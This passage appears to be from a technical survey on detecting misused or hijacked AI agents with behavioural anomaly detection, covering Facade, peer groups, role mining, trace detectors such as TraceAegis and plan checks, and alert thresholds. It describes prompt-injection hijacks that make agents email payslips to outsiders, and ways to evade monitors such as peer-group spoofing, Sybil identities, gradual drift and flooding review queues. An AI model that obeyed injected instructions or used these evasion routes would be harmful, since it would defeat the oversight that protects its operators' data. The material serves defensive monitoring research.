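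Facade combines one person's accesses into a total score by grouping similar accesses into clusters and adding up the highest score from each. Forty accesses to similar payslips, each scoring 0.9, would contribute 0.9, while three unrelated accesses scoring 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 would contribute 2.1. The total therefore rises with the variety of suspicious accesses, but Facade doesn't test whether they belong together.

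Fifteen employees tested the system by spending two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal area of work. Investigators traced 980 events to these simulated attacks. The most suspicious one ranked in the top 0.0003% of all events, which the paper reports as the false-positive rate for single accesses. Google has about 10 billion events a year after removing duplicates, so even this rate would mean reviewing about 80 events a day. Detecting attacks on three of the four targets required reviewing one event in 10,000, or more than 2,000 a day.

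Ranking people instead of events made the workload manageable. With ten audits a day, less than 0.01% of the workforce, analysts would have reached three or four of the fifteen attackers. This assumes that analysts recognise every attacker they audit, so the real number might be lower. The evaluation also used attackers who left their usual area of work, the behaviour Facade is best at finding. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't detect a rogue employee who steals files relevant to their own job.

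Alerting less often keeps the error rate low but lets many attackers go undetected. Bertrand and colleagues made the opposite trade-off. They detected most of the malicious days but also raised an alert on one in fourteen harmless days. At Google's size, that rate would produce thousands of false alerts a day.

New employees need no special treatment because the model never learns a person's identity. Someone who joins today already has a manager and a cost centre, and Facade updates these facts daily. New resources are harder to handle because a file that nobody has opened before has no list of previous users, so Facade skips the first access to it.

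Facade also tolerates some misuse in its training data. When the researchers added up to four copies of the simulated attack to the supposedly harmless records, the system could still detect the attack if reviewers checked one event in 100,000. With 256 or more copies, it performed worse than chance.

### Adapting the method to agents

Kantchelian and colleagues say that Facade does not apply to AI agents, because it describes people by their colleagues, and agents have no meetings or managers. They believe the training method could be adapted but call the choice of features an open question. Plausible features are the agent's instructions, tools and data permissions, the user it works for, and the type of ticket. Each resource could have a list of the roles that used it before, rather than the names of individual agents, since the names of short-lived sub-agents would soon be useless.

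If the descriptions of both the agent and the access contain the same session number, the model can tell real pairs from shuffled ones by matching the numbers, and it learns nothing about which accesses are appropriate. Kantchelian and colleagues call this shortcut learning. Agents' logs contain many identifiers that could cause it, including the trace IDs that a monitor needs for other purposes.

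The method could also score combinations if the operator described the context of each access by the other accesses in its session, then created artificial anomalies by swapping accesses between sessions. The model would learn the lift between one access and the rest of the session, so a payroll read in a session with an external email would get a high score. In principle, this could work even for tools too rare to count in pairs. The operator would have to test it on agents' logs before relying on it.

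### Declared and inferred roles

A monitor can use the role the operator declared for an agent or infer one from the agent's logged activity. The declared role may be out of date or too broad. An inferred role reflects the agent's actual work, but it includes any misuse in the log.

Role mining is a family of methods for inferring roles from a table of users and permissions. The software looks for a small set of roles, each a bundle of permissions, that reproduces the table when each user receives one or more of them. For agents, a table of the tools they actually use is more informative than one of permissions, because five hundred copies with the same permissions would yield a single role. Suppose six agents have used these tools:

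| Agents | Tickets | Payroll | External email | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| C and D | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| E | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| F | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Three roles are enough to describe the agents' access: tickets with payroll, tickets with external email, and tickets with source code. Agent E is assigned the payroll and email roles. This description is efficient, but it hides the fact that no other agent combines payroll with external email. An operator can instead run the method on sessions and flag any session that needs two roles.

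Poisson factorisation is a looser version of the same idea, in which an agent can belong to each group to a different degree. With either method, comparing the inferred role with the declared one is useful. If an agent's declared job is payroll but its accesses place it among the coding agents, either the label is wrong or the agent is doing something it shouldn't. The declared role is the safer reference for alerts, because an attacker who controls an agent's behaviour can gradually change its inferred role but may have no access to the operator's register.

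### Signed peer groups

Peer comparison fails if an agent can choose its peers. If a hijacked support agent claimed to belong to a group of auditors, it would be compared with a baseline in which reading payslips and emailing outsiders is normal. Sharif's AEBA draft calls this peer-group spoofing. In version 00, a peer group is valid only with a signed statement from a recognised authority. The statement must include the group's identifier, purpose and members, the authority's name, and the dates between which it applies. The monitor must check the signature, and the authority must be able to revoke membership.

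Signatures also protect against Sybil agents, false identities that one attacker creates in large numbers. Without a membership check, an attacker could register a hundred agents that all send payslips outside the company, so the real culprit would match most of its peers. The draft also requires rules that detect when one key-holder rapidly creates many identities.

A signature proves that the authority listed the agent, not that the group makes sense. If an administrator puts payroll agents and general assistants in one group, the baseline will be too permissive even though every signature is valid. Anyone relying on the statements must also decide which authorities to trust, which the draft leaves to arrangements outside the protocol.

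### An agent with little history

A new agent has no useful baseline of its own. Suppose it has completed 20 sessions without using a certain tool, while agents in its role use that tool in 10% of sessions. This is weak evidence that the new agent uses the tool less often than its peers, because an agent with a true rate of 10% has a 12% chance of not using it in 20 sessions.

The monitor can combine the two sources by treating the role as a number of imaginary earlier sessions:

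estimated rate = (own uses + weight × role rate) / (own sessions + weight)

With a weight of 50 sessions for the role, the estimate is (0 + 50 × 0.10) / (20 + 50) = 5/70, or about 0.07. On the −log₂ scale, a first use scores 3.8, compared with 3.3 for the role as a whole. If the agent still hasn't used the tool after 520 sessions, the estimate falls to 5/570, and a first use scores 6.8. For a sub-agent in its first session, the estimate is the role's rate.

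The weight determines how quickly the agent's own behaviour gains influence. With a weight of 50, the agent's history and the role have equal influence after 50 sessions. A higher weight suits copies with identical instructions, which should behave alike, and a lower one suits a role whose members differ widely. Turcotte and colleagues suggest a similar approach for people, starting each person's profile from the behaviour of similar users.

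The role matters even more for combinations. If the payroll pair occurs in 0.03% of the role's sessions, the new agent's estimate is 0.015/70, or about 0.02%. At the role's rate, an agent would need more than 3,000 sessions on average to produce one example, so its own history provides almost no information about the pair for months.

A new agent can also distort its own estimate. If an attacker controls it from the start and uses the tool in 10 of the first 20 sessions, the estimate rises to 15/70, or 0.21, and each further use looks less surprising. The monitor should also compare the agent's use with the role's rate alone. At the role's rate of 10%, the chance of 10 or more uses in 20 sessions is about 7 in a million.

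Some agents are new to one system but have already run in others. The AEBA draft lets an agent carry a signed baseline between environments, so that it doesn't need a new one in each.

### When every copy has the same fault

Peer comparison assumes that a fault affects only a few members of a group. Facade uses this assumption to reduce false alarms. It discards a suspicious access if colleagues with similar work have accessed similar resources, because several people doing the same thing usually have a business reason. This filter cut the false-positive rate for requests to internal sites and services more than twentyfold at the strictest settings. Kantchelian and colleagues consider it safe because compromising several people is much harder than compromising one.

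Compromising several identical agents may be no harder than compromising one. One poisoned help article can reach every copy that reads it, and a faulty model update can change all of them at once. In its final tuning, Facade discarded an access if it found just one similar colleague. With the same setting, two hijacked copies of a support agent would cancel each other's alerts.

Suppose a bad instruction causes all five hundred copies to email payslips outside the company in 5% of their sessions. Each copy would then match its peers exactly, so comparing them would not reveal the problem. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, so a comparison with the whole group would have put the attackers in the majority. Five hundred copies provide plenty of data about harmless variation, but their agreement isn't independent evidence that a behavior is normal.

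Comparing the whole group with its own past would still reveal the change, because the pair occurred in only 0.03% of sessions before the bad instruction and its rate then rose more than 160-fold. The AEBA draft requires both a short-term baseline (24 hours recommended) and a long-term one (90 days recommended). The long-term baseline is meant to reveal an attacker who shifts an agent's behaviour gradually, but the same comparison works for a group. An operator can also restore the peer comparison by giving new instructions to 50 copies first and comparing them with the other 450, which would not have the fault.

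Neither measure helps if the fault was there from the first day, because every copy then matches its own history, the role baseline learned from the logs and its peers. Sharif acknowledges that AEBA can't detect malicious behaviour that always stays within the baseline, and recommends verifying an agent's model and other components before deployment. A written description of the job can also help, because someone reading it can see that the support agent has no reason to send payslips to strangers.

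## Detectors tested on AI agents' traces

Most of the results so far come from logs of people's activity. Since 2025, researchers have also tested detectors on agents' traces, which are ordered records of an agent's tool calls. Few of these tests resemble the payroll problem, in which every access is familiar and only the combination is odd. The planted anomaly is usually easier to detect, such as a tool the agent never uses, a step out of order or a hostile piece of text. A detector's score therefore means little without a description of the anomalies in the test.

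### AUC and F1

The most common measure is the AUC, or area under the curve, which some papers write as AUROC. It is the fraction of pairs of one harmful and one harmless session in which the harmful session has the higher anomaly score. Suppose a detector gives four harmless sessions scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and two harmful ones 0.5 and 0.9. The harmful session scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. The curve plots the share of harmful sessions caught against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the same fraction. An AUC of 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the same scale as for Sanna Passino and colleagues' predictions for new users.

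AUC doesn't depend on the threshold or on how common attacks are. But a security team has to work at one threshold, and a detector with a respectable AUC may catch very few attacks at that threshold.

Other studies report F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of harmful sessions that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 depends on how common attacks are in the test set. If half of the sessions are harmful, a program that flags everything has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) warns against directly comparing precision figures from test sets with different proportions of attacks. The detectors below therefore can't be ranked against each other.

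### Learning a workflow from gateway logs

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that learns an agent's normal workflow from its tool calls. The detector needs only each tool's input and output and the order of the calls, all of which a gateway can record, so the prompts and the model's reasoning can stay private.

One of their test agents works in a clinic. It fetches a list of symptom keywords, asks a second tool which departments suit the patient, and then gets a checklist from each department. TraceAegis learns from normal traces and checks new ones in four steps:

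1. It assigns each tool a level, starting from the tool's earliest position in any trace. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, the agent may consult orthopaedics before psychiatry or the other way round. Each department comes third in some trace, so both end up on level 3. Whenever a tool's level changes, the program updates the other traces that contain the tool.
2. It splits traces into units. Tools on one level count as independent, so "keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics, psychiatry" becomes "keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics" and "keywords, recommendation, psychiatry".
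3. A language model writes a rule for each unit, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics", and merges it with similar ones, so that the rule comes to cover arm pain as well.
4. For a new trace, TraceAegis flags any unit that it has never seen. If all the units are familiar, a language model checks whether the conditions match the rules. A patient with foot pain whom the agent sends to the ear, nose and throat department would fail this check.

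Liu and colleagues built a second agent for purchasing requests at a car manufacturer. It finds the right division for an item, works out the budget category and submits the request. For each agent, they generated 1,300 harmless traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces contain unfamiliar sequences, for example because a user told the clinic agent to search the file system for sensitive files or because a tool's reply contained hidden instructions. The other half follow a familiar sequence but have the wrong content. For example, a request for a supplier audit, which is a service, goes to the equipment division.

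For comparison, they asked language models to judge the traces directly, then used the same models inside TraceAegis. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that each test contained 300 harmless traces alongside the 300 abnormal ones. With the model DeepSeek-V3, the errors were:

| Errors | Clinic, model alone | Clinic, TraceAegis | Purchasing, model alone | Purchasing, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
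| Missed unfamiliar sequences (of 150) | 30 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Missed wrong content (of 150) | 37 | 2 | 66 | 20 |
| Flagged harmless traces (of 300) | 15 | 10 | 12 | 21 |

The best F1 was 0.965 for the clinic and 0.936 for purchasing, although the paper's introduction swaps the two scores. TraceAegis missed far fewer anomalies than the model alone but raised more false alarms in purchasing. Results depended heavily on the model. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, TraceAegis missed 86 of the 150 purchasing traces with wrong content and flagged more than a third of the harmless clinic traces.

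Splitting the traces into units improved detection more than the rules did. With DeepSeek-V3, F1 on the clinic data fell from 0.965 to 0.908 without the rules and to 0.756 without the splitting, because the model then merged visits to several departments into one muddled rule.

A further test used an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities at a technology company. The company's red team planted 140 path anomalies, and TraceAegis found 132 (94.3%). In one attack, a file in a public code repository made the agent write its report before it had verified the code at runtime. The agent used only its normal tools, so a check on individual calls would have missed the attack. But its workflow had five stages in a fixed order, so two swapped stages were easy to spot. The paper gives no false-positive rate for this test.

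None of the comparisons includes a simple statistical method such as counting pairs of tools. Checking sequences against a list of those seen before might have caught most of the unfamiliar ones without a language model.

The splitting step would make the payroll combination harder to detect. If some of the support agent's earlier sessions contain a ticket read followed by a payroll read, and others a ticket read followed by an external email, the payroll and email tools share a level. The published algorithm would then split a new session with both accesses into the same two units, and the session would pass the structural check because both units are familiar. The rules could still catch the email if the ticket mentions only a payslip. But if an attacker writes a ticket that mentions a payslip and a laptop repair, both conditions hold and the session passes.

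### Isolation forests

An isolation forest, a method from 2008, measures how easily random cuts separate one record from the rest. To build a tree, the program takes a random sample of sessions, picks a feature such as the number of payroll reads, and divides the sample at a random value. It does the same to each part until every session is alone or the tree reaches a size limit. A session with forty payroll reads may be alone after two or three cuts, whereas one with a single read stays among similar sessions for much longer. The program builds many trees, averages the number of cuts *h* and converts it into an anomaly score:

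score = 2^(−*h* / *c*)

The constant *c* is the average number of cuts for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 sessions. A session that needs 4 cuts on average scores 0.76, and one that needs 12 scores 0.44. The method is popular in insider-threat research because it is fast and needs no examples of attacks.

An isolation forest is poorly suited to detecting unusual combinations because each cut uses only one feature. Suppose the features record only whether a session contained a payroll read and whether it contained an external email, and 3 of 10,000 earlier sessions contained both. If each tree is built from a sample of 256 sessions, about 93% of samples will include none of those three. When a tree built from such a sample cuts on payroll reads first, it puts a new session with both accesses among the payroll sessions. None of the sampled payroll sessions contains an external email,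 so the tree can't then cut on emails, and the new session gets the same score as an ordinary payroll session. If the tree cuts on emails first, the new session gets the same score as an ordinary session with an external email. An operator could give the forest a feature to cut on by adding each session's lowest pairwise lift.

### A detector trained on employees

In a 2026 preprint, Bipin Rimal tested whether a detector trained on people's behaviour works on AI agents. He mapped employees' activity logs and agents' traces onto one list of features, the Unified Behavioural Feature Schema, so that the same model could score both. In thirteen experiments across five kinds of data, he compared an isolation forest, an LSTM autoencoder and deep clustering. The LSTM autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a sequence of events and tries to rebuild it, and a large error counts as an anomaly.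 Deep clustering learns groups of similar behaviour and looks for records that fit none of them.

The isolation forest was trained on 329,000 user-days, each summarizing one employee's activity on one day. It retained 97% of its detection power on agents' traces. On benchmarks that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, it did slightly better than a detector trained on the benchmark data, with 104.8% retention.

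These percentages are hard to interpret because the abstract omits the underlying scores. If detection power means AUC, a detector that falls from 0.80 to 0.776 has retained 97%, but one that falls from 0.80 to random guessing has still retained 63%. A detector that retains 97% of its power may also have been weak to begin with. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) ran an isolation forest on simulated logs of 200 employees and 23 software services. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, it found 3% of the attacks, while a method that combined signals about linked accounts found 71%. The logs contained no language-model agents, but the result shows that an isolation forest can miss most attacks even on the kind of data it supposedly suits.

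Rimal's results on tool misuse, which the security organisation OWASP lists among the main risks of agents, show how synthetic data can mislead. On synthetic profiles, detection appeared to fail, with an AUC of about 0.52, barely better than guessing. But on 500 trajectories from the ATBench benchmark, the AUC was between 0.81 and 0.94.

The synthetic test was circular, as Rimal acknowledges. Whoever generates a synthetic profile has to decide how tool misuse changes the features. If they assume that a misused agent makes about as many calls as usual, to about as many tools, no detector that relies on those features can do much better than 0.5. If they assume ten times as many calls, almost any detector will succeed. The score therefore reflects the assumption and is weak evidence of how well a detector would catch real misuse.

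Rimal concludes that biases and blind spots carry over from people to agents along with the detectors. The only blind spot the abstract names was an artefact, so this conclusion has to rest on the other experiments. Rimal's higher score also needs some caution. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained several classifiers on labelled ATBench data, using the text of every tool call and response, and got an AUC of only 0.73 to 0.78. The two results don't contradict each other, because Rimal's range applies only to tool misuse and Zavrak's covers a different set of attacks. But it would be surprising if features designed for office workers outperformed the full text by that much.

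ATBench can't be used to test whether a detector finds unusual combinations of tools. Its 1,000 trajectories use 2,084 tools, and the median session has only two or three calls, so many of the tools can appear only once or twice. Nearly every pair of tools is new, so there is no normal behaviour to estimate lift from. A detector that succeeds on ATBench must be using some other sign of an attack.

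### When the attack is in the text

Zavrak's main experiment used RAS-Eval, a benchmark with 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. He represented each session as a graph whose nodes are tool calls. An edge connects two calls if they are consecutive or if text from one call's response reappears in the other's arguments. In the payroll example, the second rule would connect the payroll read to the email if the agent copied a payslip into the message.

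The best classifier using only metadata, mainly tool names and response lengths, had an AUC of 0.64. Adding the meaning of the arguments and responses raised the AUC to 0.92. The edges contributed little, since a similar neural network without them reached 0.90 and an ensemble of decision trees without them did best, at 0.975.

This counts against monitors that keep only tool names, but it doesn't show that combinations are uninformative. RAS-Eval's attacks mostly changed the tools' inputs and outputs, not which tools were used, so the test had hardly any unusual combinations and can't measure how well a detector finds them. The graph detector found 37% of attacks that changed only an input, such as a file path, and 87% of those that changed both inputs and outputs. An attack that made an agent email the attacker instead of the usual repair firm would change only an input.

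Zavrak also found that a common way of testing detectors, splitting the sessions at random, can inflate their scores. RAS-Eval contains 80 tasks, each of which appears in many sessions, so a random split puts the same tasks in both the training and test data. The detector can then learn to recognise a task by its tools instead of learning what an attack looks like. The metadata detector had an AUC of 0.90 with a random split, but only 0.64 when Zavrak kept the test tasks out of training. A published score for an agent detector may therefore be much too high if the paper doesn't say how it separated the tasks.

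The content scores may still be somewhat inflated. The harmless sessions come from eight language models, but all the attacks target one, so the detector could partly be recognising that model's style. The detector was also trained on labelled attacks, which a company setting up a baseline usually doesn't have.

### Steps that don't belong

A step can be harmless in itself but irrelevant to the task. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) had GPT-5 insert one to three irrelevant steps into good trajectories. In one example, an agent changing a customer's phone plan also searched for new applications to download. This test comes closer than most to presenting an odd combination of permitted accesses, although some of the inserted steps were dangerous in themselves, such as deleting a file at a risky path.

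An isolation forest scored an F1 of only 0.53 on a test set of 836 anomalous and 1,000 good trajectories. Flagging every trajectory would have scored about 0.63. Advani had converted each step's text into a list of numbers and averaged the lists over the trajectory, which dilutes a single odd step among many normal ones. The average may even fall in the middle of the data and look especially normal, as the mixed payroll session's topic shares did.

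Advani's own detector is a neural network that reads the steps in order and compares them with the task. It had an F1 of 0.92 overall, 0.96 on trajectories of two to five steps, and 0.87 on those with eleven or more. Language models acting as judges scored between 0.81 and 0.95 but took at least 17 times as long per trajectory.

The good trajectories used for training and testing came from the same two collections. Advani also acknowledges a risk of circularity because GPT-5 wrote the anomalies. GPT-5 was prompted for steps that were "logically inconsistent with the sequence", but a real attacker has good reason to choose steps that look consistent. The detector flagged 86% of the anomalous trajectories in RAS-Eval and 92% of those in a collection of failure logs. Neither set included harmless trajectories, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

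*TrajAD* (2026) also perturbs good trajectories, then trains a language model to find where each one went wrong. Its targets include endless loops and redundant actions. These are worth catching, but an agent stuck in a loop mostly wastes money, and a session used to steal data may contain no redundant steps.

### Familiar tools in the wrong hands

Shavit (2026) ran the most relevant test for permitted accesses in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*. He used logged runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles email, calendars and files while attackers hide instructions in what it reads. A single run has three to five calls, too few for a behavioural profile, so he joined runs into sessions of about 51 calls.

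He created twelve simulated users, each with a different mix of email, calendar, file and other tasks, and tested three attacks. In a takeover, another user's tasks replace the original user's partway through the session. In a gradual change, the same replacement happens little by little. In a hijacking, hidden instructions make the agent issue harmful calls during an otherwise normal session. The takeover and the gradual change contain only ordinary tasks, so nothing in them is forbidden or unusual by itself.

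The behavioural detectors looked at the last 20 calls and measured how often each tool appeared, how varied its arguments were and how fast the calls came. One compared these figures with the user's earlier sessions, the other with a running estimate of what was normal in the current session, which it kept updating as the session went on. Shavit also tested a check against a plan. Before the agent reads anything, a language model lists the tools and arguments that the user's request should need, and ordinary code then flags any call outside that list. With thresholds that flagged 5% of harmless calls, the detectors found these shares of the malicious ones:

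| Detector | Takeover | Gradual change | Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile from earlier sessions | 24% | 13% | 7% |
| Profile from the current session | 12% | 15% | 11% |
| Check against the plan | 5% | 5% | 76% |

Random flagging would find 5%. The profile from earlier sessions had an AUC of 0.77 for takeovers, but it missed three-quarters of the malicious calls and flagged two or three harmless calls in every session. In shorter sessions of about 20 calls, the profile from the current session was little better than guessing.

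The plan worked much better against hijacking because an injected call usually has nothing to do with the request. In one run, a user asked who else was coming to a networking event. The calendar entry contained an instruction to email an attacker, and the check stopped the email because the plan listed only calendar and contact lookups. The agent was allowed to send email, so this was an unexpected use of a permitted tool, like the payroll theft.

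The plan check can't detect a takeover, because it treats every request as legitimate. If a thief uses a stolen account to ask for forty payslips, the plan will include payroll reads. Shavit suggests basing the plan on the user's standing role instead of the latest request, but didn't test this. When he added the plan check's result to the behavioural profile, the profile became worse at detecting takeovers and gradual changes.

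In its strictest form, the plan check reduced successful injections from 45.7% to 3.3% but flagged 40% of harmless tasks, many of them for looking up the user's own data. Shavit then exempted such lookups, since an injected read does no harm until the agent changes or sends something, and found that the check stopped just as many harmful steps as before. With this exemption, the monitor in the payroll example would ignore the payslip reads and judge only the email. This works as long as comparing the email with the plan reveals that it is out of place.

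All these figures come from replaying logs of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In a small pilot with the newer GPT-5.2, the same attack failed in all 20 runs even without a defence. The simulated users were quite similar to one another, and more distinctive users might be easier to profile.

### Do methods for people carry over?

There are reasonable arguments that statistical profiles used to detect human insiders should also work on AI agents. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) argues that programmed objectives and constraints make agents more predictable than people in some respects, but also allow more sophisticated evasion. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) write about personnel security, the practice of managing risks from trusted employees. They complain that the field has no meaningful interplay with AI, and argue that its long experience with insiders can inform work on AI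 insider risk. Their argument is about personnel security as a whole, and statistical profiles are only one part of it.

Sceptics point to how much agents' behaviour varies and how briefly agents run. The Australian Signals Directorate warned in its guidance that the same prompt can lead to different actions, which makes any baseline less clear. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that detecting a slow change requires baselines that last across sessions, and that current frameworks for deploying agents lack the infrastructure for them. It adds that monitoring cannot catch a dormant backdoor, a harmful behaviour built into the model that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. Ciocarlie and colleagues note that a detector trained on one company's users rarely transfers directly even to another company's users, because each company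 has its own roles and workflows.

Companies that sell monitoring software are sceptical of existing tools. Exabeam's *Agent Behavior Analytics* claims that baselines of user behaviour no longer apply because agents act under inherited credentials, and DTEX's *Why Human and AI Insiders Demand a New Risk Model* calls risk models designed for people a blind spot. Exabeam's *Why AI Agents Behave Like Insiders in the Agentic Enterprise* makes a sales claim rather than reporting a measurement: that judging whether behaviour makes sense for an agent's workflow can reveal misused automation and compromised agents.

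The measurements suggest that how well the detectors work depends mostly on how narrow the agent's job is. The agents in the TraceAegis tests follow nearly fixed workflows, as few employees do, so a few hundred traces can cover most of their legitimate behaviour, and departures are easy to see. Shavit's simulated users use the same general assistant for all kinds of office work, and the profiles there were weak. That weakness isn't peculiar to agents, since the variety came from the users' requests. The hospital study of topic models found the same difference between people in specialised and broad roles.

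The objection that agents are short-lived holds for single runs, since an AgentDojo run has only three to five calls. Pooling runs helps only partly. In Shavit's tests, using earlier sessions doubled the detection of takeovers but did not improve the detection of gradual change. Pooling should work better for identical copies of a narrow agent, though none of these studies tested this.

Rimal moved a trained model from employees to agents, and the 97% retention is the best evidence that this can work, despite the doubts about transfer between companies. The reason may be that his features are general enough to capture bursts of unusual activity in any log. If so, the model would be of little use against a payroll theft that causes no such burst. An operator with five hundred support agents has little need for a model of office workers anyway. It would be more useful to transfer the methods,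 such as lift, topic mixtures and peer comparison, and fit them to agents' logs. No one has yet tested this for combinations of permitted accesses.

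## From anomaly scores to alerts people can review

An anomaly score becomes an alert when it exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, an operator can score a batch of sessions it believes are harmless and set the threshold so that only a small share score above it. If 1% of those sessions exceed it, about 1% of future harmless sessions will trigger alerts, provided the agents keep behaving as they did. A very low false-alert rate requires a large batch. If the target is one false alert in 10,000 sessions and the batch contains only 10,000, a single odd session can determine the threshold.

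### Base rates

Harmful sessions are rare, so even a small false-positive rate produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 sessions a day, 10 of them are harmful, and the detector catches 90% of those. That gives nine true alerts a day on average, and the number of false ones depends on the 99,990 harmless sessions:

| False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
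|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each alert, the first row requires 21 people working eight-hour shifts, and the second requires a little over two. The table keeps detection at 90% in every row, which is optimistic because a stricter threshold misses more harmful sessions in practice.

Few of the detectors tested so far would come close to the last row. TraceAegis flagged 10 of 300 harmless clinic traces, a rate that would produce over 3,300 false alerts a day here. Facade is an exception, with false-positive rates between 0.0003% and 0.01% for single accesses.

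A high published precision can be misleading for the same reason. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* reports 92% precision for a detector of anomalies in hospital access logs, but 113 of the 2,000 test entries were anomalies. If only one entry in 10,000 were harmful, the same detector's precision would be about 2%. Accuracy is even less informative. *Securing electronic health records against insider threats* reports about 99% accuracy for a classifier trained on labelled data from a UK hospital. If one session in 10,000 were harmful, a program that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate.

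### Every pair is another chance of a false alarm

The rates in the table apply to whole sessions, but a monitor that looks for odd combinations tests every pair in a session. A session with 20 resources contains 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. If each pair has one chance in 10,000 of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁹⁰ = 1.9%

If every session were this size, there would be about 1,900 false alerts a day. Testing the 1,140 triples at the same error rate would flag 11% of harmless sessions.

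Long sessions are the most likely to trigger false alarms. A session with 5 resources has 10 pairs and a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, while one with 50 has 1,225 pairs and a 12% chance. Reviewers would therefore see mainly sessions in which the agent was busy. To keep the rate at 0.1% for a session with 20 resources, the monitor could allow only one false alarm per 190,000 pairs, and few logs are long enough to set such a threshold reliably.

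It is better to give each session a single score, such as the lowest smoothed lift among its pairs, and compare it with the scores of harmless sessions of similar length. This also accounts for the fact that the tests aren't independent, since one unfamiliar resource can make 19 pairs look odd at once.

### Reducing the number of alerts

A fixed threshold produces a different number of alerts each day, but the reviewers' hours stay the same. The monitor can instead rank the day's sessions by score and give reviewers the top 50, much as Google's analysts could audit the ten most suspicious people a day. But this limit can hide a large attack. If an injected instruction affects 300 sessions, at least 250 of them will go unreviewed that day. An attacker could also submit strange but harmless requests to push the real theft down the list. An operator can guard against both by also counting the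 sessions that exceed a fixed threshold, even if nobody has time to open them all.

Alerting only when two signals agree can greatly reduce false alerts if their errors are independent. For example, two detectors might each flag 1% of harmless sessions and 90% of harmful ones. If their errors are unrelated, both flag only 0.01% of harmless sessions and 81% of harmful ones. Among 100,000 harmless sessions and 10 harmful ones, that gives 10 false alerts and 8 true ones, a precision of about 45%. If one in five of the first detector's false alarms also triggers the second, there are 200 false alerts and the precision is 4%. Lift and topic mixtures would probably share false alarms, because an unusual ticket affects both. Either would be better combined with a check that uses different information, such as Shavit's comparison of each call with a plan.

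One extreme signal can raise an average of several signals, but it can't satisfy a rule that requires two. Boddy, Hurst and colleagues (2019), in *A Hybrid Density-Based Outlier Detection Model for Privacy in Electronic Patient Record*, scored each entry in a hospital's log by averaging four anomaly scores, for the user, the device, the patient and the routine (the actions performed on the record). In the top-ranked entry, the routine scored 13.3 and the other three about 1.1 each, for an average of 4.1. Each of the ten highest-ranked entries ranked that high because of one extreme score. The method therefore found rare values, the weakness that Das and Schneider had described in likelihood rankings, and would miss two common accesses that rarely occur together.

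The monitor can also weight scores by the sensitivity of the data. Two sessions may contain equally unusual pairs, one combining payslips with an external email and the other combining the holiday calendar with a help article. A weight of 10 for the first and 1 for the second puts the payslip session first in the queue. The weights reflect possible damage, not the likelihood of an attack, so the payslip session may still be harmless. They also depend on correct labels, and an unlabeled confidential file will end up at the bottom of the queue.

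Grouping related alerts reduces reviewers' work without changing which sessions the monitor flags. If an agent reads forty payslips and sends one external email, a monitor that alerts on each payslip-email pair produces forty alerts about the same session, but the reviewer needs only one. Thirty flagged sessions that began with the same attachment can also become one case, and the shared attachment is useful evidence.

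### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer can't tell what happened from a score of 7.6. An alert about the payroll session should name the combination (forty payslip reads followed by an email to an outside address) and show that 600 sessions in 10,000 were expected to contain it and three did. It should include both counts because a reviewer can't judge how much evidence there is from the ratio alone.

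The reviewer also needs to see the agent's task. If the ticket asks about one payslip and a broken laptop, the email may be proper, but reading the other 39 payslips isn't. Without the ticket, the reviewer would have to infer the request from the tool calls. In Siwicki's *Cybersecurity 'context' matters when protecting patient data, expert says*, Vanderbilt University researcher Daniel Fabbri says hospitals should look beyond the number of accesses to the context of each one. Fabbri also runs a company, Maize Analytics, but the payroll case supports his point, since an audit could justify forty reads that this ticket doesn't.

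### Evidence from hospitals

Most of the evidence on human review comes from hospitals, whose privacy officers have checked access logs for years. In 2011, Boxwala, Kim and colleagues used two months of logs and other organisational data to calculate 26 features that might reveal suspicious access to patients' records. Privacy officers labelled 1,291 events as suspicious or appropriate. The researchers trained two standard classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector machine, on these events, then tested both on 58 other suspicious events. One classifier found 44 (76%) and the other found 46 (79%).

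This shows that a model can learn some of what privacy officers look for. We can't tell from this how many alerts the officers would receive, because a test set of suspicious events can't be used to measure false alarms. The labels also record the officers' judgement, so a model trained on them will tend to repeat any consistent mistakes the officers make.

Boddy and colleagues audited 1,007,727 log entries from 18 months at a specialist hospital in Liverpool, without labels. They used the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a record is with how isolated its neighbours are, so an ordinary record scores about 1. They set the threshold for the average score at 2, and 145 entries (0.014% of the log) exceeded it. An earlier version had flagged whole users and patients, so an analyst would have had to search a user's entire history to find one bad access.

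A reviewer could easily handle 145 entries in 18 months, about one every four days. But Boddy and colleagues left testing with analysts for later, so nobody had confirmed that any of the 145 was improper. The list is short because of the threshold they chose, and a threshold of 3 would have made it even shorter. The audit also doesn't show how many improper accesses scored below 2.

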